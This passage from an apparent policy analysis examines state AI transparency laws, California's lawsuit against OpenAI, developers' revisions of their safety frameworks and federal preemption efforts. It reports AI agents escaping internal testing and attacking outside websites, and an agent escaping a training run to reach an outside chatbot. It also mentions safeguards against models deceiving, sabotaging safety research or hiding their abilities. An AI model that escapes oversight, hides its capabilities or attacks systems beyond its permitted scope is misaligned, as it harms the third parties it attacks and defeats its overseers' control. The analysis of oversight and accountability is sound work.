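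New York might also be able to fix the definition's main weakness soonest. Its new office can consider adopting a rule that requires further reports, including reports on losses of control that injured nobody. OpenAI might challenge such a rule as an attempt to rewrite the statute's definition. But the office could reasonably argue that these incidents bear on safety and transparency, the grounds the act gives for requiring further reports.

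### Fifteen states write a letter

State attorneys general could get involved without an AI statute. In August, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI asserting that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Most signatories came from Republican-led states, including Texas, Florida and Utah, whose frontier AI bill the White House had opposed in February. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois did not sign.

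The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, protect employees who reported misconduct, and stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. The last demand went further than anything SB 53 allows a California official to order. But the letter was not legally binding, so OpenAI could have continued testing without the refusal itself breaking any law.

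The demand about records had more force, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks court sanctions if a lawsuit follows. The letter thus protected information that the states might later need, even though they had no immediate way to see it.

Pennsylvania's announcement also mistakenly described OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model. The agents had escaped from internal testing, so a rule about releases would not have covered the July attack. Officials who misunderstand this might propose the wrong remedy.

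### The investigation and the subpoena

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. The same month, he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models, according to a press release from his office.

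On 30 September the California attorney general's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that it can issue without a judge's approval and before filing a lawsuit. A subpoena can give the state information about a company that SB 53 does not, because the attorney general chooses the questions. If the company does not comply, the state needs a court to compel it.

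Bonta claims that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also accuses the company of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about and of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to.

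By Bonta's account, his office still learned from the investigation of more than 80 losses of control, which is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. His office's press release said "at least 80", and neither figure means that the agents carried out 80 successful attacks. Some of the incidents might have been trivial, and the state cannot easily tell which without details of each one.

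### The safety promises of 2025

Bonta also had authority over OpenAI that he lacked over its competitors, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and California's attorney general supervises charities. When OpenAI sought a more conventional corporate structure for its business, his office spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he announced concessions from OpenAI on the use of charitable assets, on safety, and on keeping the company in California.

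Shopifreaks relayed that the resulting agreement was binding and required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. An approval of this kind can give state officials strong leverage, because they can delay or refuse what the company wants and so can obtain promises that no legislature has required.

The opportunity does not come up regularly, though, and the state then has to check whether the company keeps its promises. In May 2026, before the attack, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). They argued that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cast doubt on the company's governance.

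After the attack, OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's review, according to Fortune. A committee inside the company can act faster than a court and understands the technology better than most officials, but it is part of the organization whose conduct it has to judge. Having such a committee was not enough to prevent a serious loss of control. The attack does not prove that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement, since a committee may review a model carefully and still misjudge it.

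### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. Neither the Associated Press nor AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reported a claim under SB 53.

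The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring it had promised in its Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

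These allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published framework and bars it from misleading the public about doing so. The state may be able to use SB 53 without a separate claim, because a practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta may also have preferred the Unfair Competition Law because it lets a court order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for penalties. SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so OpenAI cannot easily argue that no other law covers an incident too minor for SB 53.

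A public nuisance, such as factory smoke or a blocked highway, unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares. Bonta argues that agents that escape from testing endanger anyone who relies on a connected computer. OpenAI might reply that the July attack is over and mainly harmed one company. The state therefore needs to show a continuing danger, and it cites other alleged incidents involving the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and OpenAI's own research systems.

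Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. California cities and counties used it to sue lead paint makers, who eventually agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. Unlike those cases, OpenAI's involves an alleged danger from a company's own testing, before it sells anything, which makes it more like older cases about dangerous activities on a landowner's property than like a product dispute.

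Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance and give up profits from it. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The total penalty would depend on how a judge counted violations. With two defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting each of the agents' 17,600 actions would bring the total to $88 million. The claim about misleading statements could produce a much larger total. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court tied the number of violations to the number of people who received a misrepresentation, and OpenAI has a great many customers.

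OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems also hacked into places they should not have. These disclosures support OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out, but they also make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

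The state's allegations are unproven, and the court has not tested them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried out the attack, which it called a "warning shot". The parties dispute whether OpenAI's precautions were unlawful, whether it misled people about them, and what, if anything, a judge should order.

### A court order as a means of control

A judge could issue an injunction requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests, monitor agents continually, or stop a type of experiment until it meets specified conditions. If OpenAI disobeyed, it could be held in contempt. General law thus gives California a power that legislators removed when they replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, although the state must first persuade a court that OpenAI's conduct is unlawful.

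The difficulty is that a lawsuit takes time to file and resolve. Bonta filed the suit 130 days after the first recorded action in the attack. He can ask for a preliminary injunction before trial, but a judge would first need to see evidence and hear OpenAI's objections. A full case can take far longer. The lead paint lawsuit began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019. An order about testing a particular AI model would be useless after that long.

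Another alleged incident shows how quickly controls sometimes have to work. On 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stopped it. A court could not have intervened in those two hours and could only have required OpenAI to install an automatic stop beforehand.

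OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire. California served its subpoena the day before training resumed. OpenAI decided when to stop and restart, and the state had no power to extend the pause by its own order while it waited for answers.

A lawsuit also depends on an official deciding to bring one, and California has financial reasons to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state's companies attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but an attorney general with different priorities might not have.

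An injunction against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Meta or anyone else outside the case, but a finding that inadequate monitoring is an unfair business practice could influence the whole industry. If OpenAI settled, the court might never rule on that question. A settlement could give California an independent monitor and access to OpenAI's test records, but the state would still rely on what other developers reported about themselves.

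## Do transparency duties change what developers do?

California sued OpenAI under laws that apply to any business, nine months after a watchdog group had accused the company of violating SB 53. A sceptic could conclude that SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it, give a state something to read and no means of acting on it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A control action must be able to change what the developer does.
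2. These laws let the developer choose its own level of safety.
3. The state cannot use them to stop a release.
4. The penalty for breaking them is too small to matter.
5. The duties therefore supply feedback only.

Premise 1 uses Leveson and Thomas's definition of control, which does not require complete obedience, so a duty qualifies if it can change some decisions. Premises 2 and 3 describe the statutes accurately. But a university that lets students choose their own essay deadlines and deducts marks for lateness still has some control over when the essays arrive. Whether SB 53 works the same way depends on how firmly a company's promises bind it and what it loses by breaking them.

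### Holding a company to its own words

The reply to premise 2 is that a developer chooses its level of safety once and must then keep to it. The first public test came in early February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

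The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI appeared not to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

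OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. The company conceded that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxies.

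The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous.

OpenAI may have the better reading of its own framework, but legislators should worry that it published that reading in the document that accompanied the release. If a developer can decide what an unclear promise means once the promise becomes inconvenient, the duty to follow the framework binds it only where the wording is unambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it had announced no action over the release by early December. The Midas Project could not sue over noncompliance because the act gives outsiders no right to do so, as National Law Review noted.

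The law still changed the dispute. A year earlier, the allegation would only have embarrassed OpenAI. In February, the company had to declare itself "confident in our compliance" with a statute, and it could face penalties if it was wrong. The episode also suggests that developers have an incentive to delay classifying their models. OpenAI triggered the disputed promise by classifying its model cautiously, and a company that waited for definitive evidence would have avoided the dispute. If prosecutors punish broken promises but cannot punish late classification, some lawyers will advise companies to classify late.

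### False statements, employees and outside pressure

The ban on misleading statements differs from the duty to follow a framework because a company cannot amend what it has already told the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. But it argues that the incentive to mislead is weak, because regulators can use the written record of these reports if the claims later prove false.

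The suit against OpenAI partly supports them, since the California Attorney General's Office relies heavily on OpenAI's past assurances. If those assurances were misleading, as the office alleges, the prospect of a written record did not stop the company from giving them.

Whistleblower protection could affect decisions before anything goes wrong. Developers must give employees who handle critical safety risks a yearly notice of their rights, and those employees must acknowledge it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A manager who overrules the safety team knows that its members have read about their right to report him, which may be enough to change a close decision. This effect is hard to measure because a manager who changes his mind leaves no public trace.

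Investors, insurers and business customers might also act on what developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues for independent scoring of the frameworks because scores would let investors judge their exposure to AI risks and let companies that build on a model see what liability they might inherit. Detailed scores would also show each developer which criteria it missed, and comparing developers would show that a practice is feasible if a rival already follows it.

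Investors and insurers could plausibly change their terms because of SB 53 documents, but there is little public evidence so far that any have. A framework's score also measures only the quality of what a company promises, so a company could score well even if its engineers ignore the framework.

Lawmakers have the clearest record of responding to disclosures. In September 2026, after months of disclosures about escaped agents, Newsom signed the two auditing bills and ordered work on a "kill switch". But SB 53's reporting system did not produce those disclosures. AI companies often revealed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency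 "even when significance is uncertain". That goes well beyond SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and public embarrassment explains it better than the statute does. However, if OpenAI wrote the same promise into its frontier AI framework, California could penalize it for breaking it.

### What $1 million means to a developer

*Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, as printed by Counsel Stack (2026), caps the penalty at $1 million per violation for every large developer. A developer at the $500 million annual revenue threshold earns that much in about seventeen and a half hours.

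The leading developers are far larger. Press reports in 2026 put the annualized revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of billions of dollars. These figures are unaudited, and "annualized" usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. At an illustrative $40 billion a year, a developer takes in $1 million about every thirteen minutes.

How a court counts violations matters much more than the cap. Suppose a developer promises a safeguard for its models and then leaves it off three of them for 90 days:

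| How the court counts | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $40 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure to follow the framework | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0025% |
| Each day | $90 million | 18% | 0.225% |
| Each day for each model | $270 million | 54% | 0.675% |

The same count of violations could ruin the smaller company and barely affect the larger one. A judge worried about fairness to a company near the threshold might therefore choose a counting method that leaves the act's penalties too small to deter the largest companies, though the judge could also count many violations and set a low amount for each. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a first violation involving a model that used $1 billion of computing could have cost $100 million.

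Revenue is only a rough guide to deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break a promise would compare the penalty with what it would gain. Suppose a promised test would delay a launch by two weeks, and the new model would bring in 5 percent of the larger developer's revenue. Two weeks of those sales are worth about $77 million. If the company thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught and sued, the penalty would have to exceed about $307 million, equal to 307 violations at the maximum penalty, to make breaking the promise unprofitable on average. This calculation ignores that the delay would only postpone some of the sales, and that a public finding of lawbreaking could lose the company customers and staff.

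Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) called $1 million a high ceiling that would probably encourage companies to comply and keep records. Writing and posting a document costs far less than that, so the penalty should be enough to get the documents published. Premise 4 is therefore wrong about paperwork, but it still holds for promises that are expensive to keep, at least if courts count few separate violations.

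### How easily can a developer loosen its framework?

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with it. The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). Anthropic argued that the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments as models improved (Wu, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, 2025).

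Nine weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its older and better-known safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version had committed the company to pause training a model that reached a certain capability level until the matching security measures were in place. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, and only while it believed it had a significant lead.

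Anthropic openly explained this at length, saying that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" and would leave other risks for the industry to address together. It also added new commitments, and the new policy provides for a risk report every three to six months. But many smaller changes were harder to find. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision would learn what had changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words. It did not clearly identify 58 of 86 material changes, and it did not mention 27 of those even in general terms. One was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

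The rewrite is better evidence about company policy than about SB 53, because Anthropic had put its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise in the scaling policy would therefore not automatically violate the act. Six days after the rewrite, Anthropic also revised the risk tiers in all four of the compliance framework's risk categories, "to better align with our evolving threat models". Outsiders cannot tell whether the revision loosened anything, because Anthropic had removed the earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu collected the documents.

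Anthropic apparently moved one set of commitments from its voluntary scaling policy to its legal compliance framework. The old policy had called for independent validation of threat models, audits of a sample of security controls, and testing by expert hackers with a record in recognized competitions. The nearest equivalent in the framework is that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". California may now enforce this commitment, but an attorney general would find it much harder to prove that reviews were not regular than that the company had skipped a sample audit. The change in wording is what one would expect if legal liability encourages vague drafting, although a single example can't establish Anthropic's reason.

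Zhu traced twelve revisions by seven developers. For eight of these, the companies gave some account of the revision but did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes. They missed 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments. When these are included, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes.

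Some of the individual changes are striking:

- Meta's old policy was not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. From April 2026 it could release one if it had strong evidence that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta listed this change openly.
- xAI had set a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a particular test. In June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general standard of acceptable risk.
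- Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision went the other way, strengthening ten of the sixteen existing commitments that it changed.

Zhu found 44 material changes in xAI's June revision, including 24 that weakened the document, and no explanation from the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its justification for a material change within 30 days. xAI seems to have neglected this duty, unless it published a justification that Zhu missed or falls outside the act's definition of a large developer. An official could check this quickly. Zhu does not accuse the company of a violation, and the act does not define "material modification".

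These numbers need some caution because *Silent Revision* has a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the changes, and no other person coded them independently. The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed but less well on whether the company had clearly announced the change. The study also measures only documents, so a developer may have weakened a promise but kept the practice, or the reverse.

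Still, the comparison of texts shows that SB 53 requires little of a company that wants to loosen its framework. The company must give its reasons but need not list what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it loosens or tightens the framework, in a form that readers can check against the text. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its scaling policy, but not of version 3.0, the largest revision.

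### What the law caused and what companies already did

Developers were already doing most of what SB 53 requires before it became law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, citing its own safety policy and system cards as examples. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the more ambitious bills failed. A safety framework that a company first published in 2023 is therefore not evidence that SB 53, which passed in 2025, works.

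Companies were also loosening their promises before the act. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account. In revisions before 2026, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72 percent afterwards.

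Companies failed to identify 60 percent of their changes in three revisions before 2026 and 67 percent in five revisions afterwards. That share should have fallen once the act took effect if the duty to justify changes had made companies more candid. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made companies less candid, but the figures don't support Anthropic's prediction about quiet abandonment.

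A few changes look like responses to legislation. Anthropic wrote a new compliance document less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. xAI reissued its risk policy two days before the law took effect, with a title close to the term the statute uses. Eight of the nine material changes in that version strengthened or added a commitment, but six months later xAI weakened many more commitments than it had strengthened or added.

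Microsoft responded to SB 53 by loosening a commitment, which the legislature presumably did not intend. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, explaining that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, a minimum aimed at developers with weaker practices, and this gave Microsoft a defensible reason to relax its own.

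Even in these cases, California's influence is hard to separate from the European Union's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a framework and a review at least every twelve months, and Anthropic's compliance document uses the European term "systemic risk". A company that sells in both places may have been responding to the EU code as much as to SB 53. SB 53's clearest effects are that some documents exist in a particular form and that companies now face legal risk if they depart from them. It is still unknown whether any developer ran an extra test or held back a model because of the act.

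### Disclosure laws in other industries

Researchers have measured the effect of disclosure in industries with better data. In 2010 Congress required mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records elsewhere, so the law revealed almost nothing new. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the affected mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. At the affected mines, safety citations fell by 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and labour productivity by about 0.9 percent. Showing the records to investors was apparently enough to cause these changes.

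Drinking water gives a similar result. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to report contaminants and violations to their customers each year, and larger suppliers have had to mail the report to every household. In a study of Massachusetts suppliers, *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead estimated that those required to mail reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent.

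A famous finding about restaurant hygiene grades has held up less well. Los Angeles County made restaurants display the grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used better data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grading began, and that neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

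The mining and water studies are good evidence that disclosure can change conduct. But those companies had to disclose results, such as injuries and contaminated samples, that officials had defined in advance and readers could compare from year to year. SB 53 mainly makes developers publish plans, along with summaries of tests they designed themselves. The closest equivalent to a mine's injury record would be a developer's count of safety incidents, but California keeps incident reports confidential, and its annual summary of them must not identify the companies. Investors therefore cannot use SB 53 to compare how often developers lose control of their models, although that kind of figure seems to have influenced mine owners.

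### Classifying the duties

Two of the main duties in these laws restrict what a developer may do, at least until it rewrites its framework, so the sceptic's conclusion is too broad. It is right about most of the other duties. In the table, a control action is weak if the developer can escape it easily or by its own decision, and strong if the state can impose a limit the developer did not choose. The last two rows cover measures that are not law and are included for comparison.

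| Duty or power | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Feedback | The developer decides what level of risk to accept |
| Follow the published framework | Weak control action | A breach carries a penalty, but the developer writes the terms and can change them |
| Publish a report at release | Feedback | The state need not approve the report or the release |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Weak control action | It restricts what a developer says, and affects safety only if the developer has made a specific claim |
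| Explain changes to the framework | Feedback | A poor explanation does not undo the change |
| Send confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Feedback | The receiving office cannot order a change |
| Report critical safety incidents | Feedback | The report may prompt an investigation but requires no repair |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Feedback | It keeps information flowing; courts can protect the employee but cannot use this power to restrict the model |
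| Register with New York's office, from 2027 | Weak control action | Operating without a filing is illegal, but the office cannot refuse one because a model is dangerous |
| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Feedback | The auditor can expose a broken promise but cannot stop a release |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk (SB 1047, vetoed) | Strong control action | A court could have blocked the release under a standard set by the state |
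| Halt a model on an emergency order (recommended to Newsom in November 2026) | Strong control action | Officials could act first, and the developer would have to ask a court to suspend the order |

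## Attempts to remove state rules without replacing them

Congress could end all the duties that states impose on frontier developers with a single clause, and the Constitution does not require it to replace them with federal ones. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to pass such a clause. After both attempts failed, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department and several agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress agreed on a national standard.

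### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill, which ran to more than a thousand pages, included a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, criminal penalties, and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

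The bill contained no federal safety rule for AI developers. Trump signed the final package on 4 July 2025. If it had still included the House's moratorium, California could not have enforced SB 53 until July 2035. Attorney General Bonta could probably still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because he relied on general laws.

The Senate took up the bill under reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority, without the sixty votes usually needed to end debate. Each provision must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws has none. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. The committee's text of 5 June tied the ten-year pause to $500 million of new funds for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program,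 which extends internet service to places that lack it, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

Under the Senate version, a state could keep its AI laws by turning down the money. Divided evenly among 56 states and territories, $500 million comes to about $9 million each, which California could easily have done without. States had more to lose if the condition also applied to the $42 billion that Congress had put into the program in 2021. Cruz said it applied only to the new money, but critics thought the bill's wording also put existing grants at risk.

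The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Few of them were mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on children's safety and privacy laws. Her state had also passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Other Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the risk to broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

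Microsoft and Meta had made the moratorium a top priority, and Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). To save it, Cruz negotiated with Blackburn over the last weekend of June. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, including ones on child safety and artists' likenesses. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so companies could have challenged almost any of them on that ground. Cantwell called the new version "just another giveaway" to technology companies, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

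Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025.

### Why the margin misleads

The vote overstates how many senators opposed preempting state AI laws. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, and Blackburn had accepted a five-year pause only days before. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who opposed the amendment, according to Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation*. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium's supporters expected to lose and had nothing to gain by continuing to defend it. They also wanted to finish the tax bill before the 4 July holiday. The Senate passed that bill later the same day by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

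The 99 senators also had different reasons for their votes. One worried about broadband grants might accept a moratorium with no funding condition, and one worried about children might accept a firmer exemption. Cantwell herself said the result would let Congress work on a national framework. The vote is good evidence that the Senate would not pass this moratorium in this bill, but much weaker evidence about whether senators would trade state laws for a federal standard.

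The House vote in May is an equally poor measure of support for the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the bill contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

### The defence bill

In November 2025 Republican leaders looked to another bill as a way to pass preemption, the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members are reluctant to vote it down over a single provision. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he was considering adding preemption to the bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to replace the patchwork of state rules with one federal standard.

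But the leaders had not agreed on a federal standard to go with the ban. State officials of both parties objected again, as did some Republicans in Congress. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure, and Congress passed the bill without it.

A bare moratorium would be even harder to pass in the next Congress. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to prohibit preemption of state AI laws (Crowell & Moring, *State AG News*, 2026). In November voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). No Democratic senator voted to keep the moratorium in 2025.

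### What the executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. The order commits the administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until one exists, it directs officials to act against the most onerous state laws.

The order has no direct effect on any state law. It also gives private parties no enforceable rights, so a developer could not cite it as a defence if California sued. Its practical effect comes from the measures it initiates.

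| Instrument | Legal force | What it had produced |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Can bring or join lawsuits, but only a court can block a state law | The department joined one suit, against Colorado; a wider task force has since absorbed this one |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | None by itself; it triggers other steps | Still unpublished more than six weeks after the deadline of 11 March 2026 |
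| Conditions on broadband money and other grants | Officials can withhold money only as far as Congress allows | The broadband condition applies to states on the Commerce list, so it could not operate without one |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding | A rule could preempt state law if Congress has given the FCC authority over the subject | Its 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce list appears |
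| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Guidance on how the FTC interprets its own statute | A proposal in July 2026 |
| Recommendation to Congress | None unless Congress acts | A White House framework in March 2026 |

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January, created the task force of that name on time and gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflicted with the president's policy. In October a new attorney general, Todd Blanche, moved that work into a Super Intelligence Task Force. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.) According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new body coordinates criminal and civil cases, recommends enforcement priorities and concentrates on misuse of the technology. Its members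 include the FBI and the department's antitrust and national security divisions, as MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reported. The department can still sue states, but such lawsuits are now one of the group's many tasks.

The Commerce Department's list has no legal force, but it matters because two other instruments depend on it. At a minimum, the department had to identify laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the list was still missing after the Justice Department joined that lawsuit on 24 April. The delay let the administration avoid choosing between a list that included Texas or Utah, which would have angered allies, and one that covered only Democratic states, which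 would have looked partisan in court.

### Money as a lever

The order makes states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its internet connections. The administration estimated these funds at about $21 billion nationally, far more than the $500 million in Cruz's bill.

The Commerce Department's authority to withhold the money is doubtful. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let the federal government withhold a small share of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But Congress had written that condition into a statute, and the Court requires Congress to state such conditions clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. The 2021 law that created BEAD contains no condition about AI regulation. The department would have to find authority in the program's general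 provisions, and the order limits the condition to what federal law allows.

The order also directs every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law could receive a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. If California accepted a three-year grant on those terms, SB 53 would remain law, but developers would know that the attorney general could not enforce it during that time. Agencies could ask for such agreements without waiting for the Commerce list, because the order covers any state law that conflicts with its policy.

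### The two commissions

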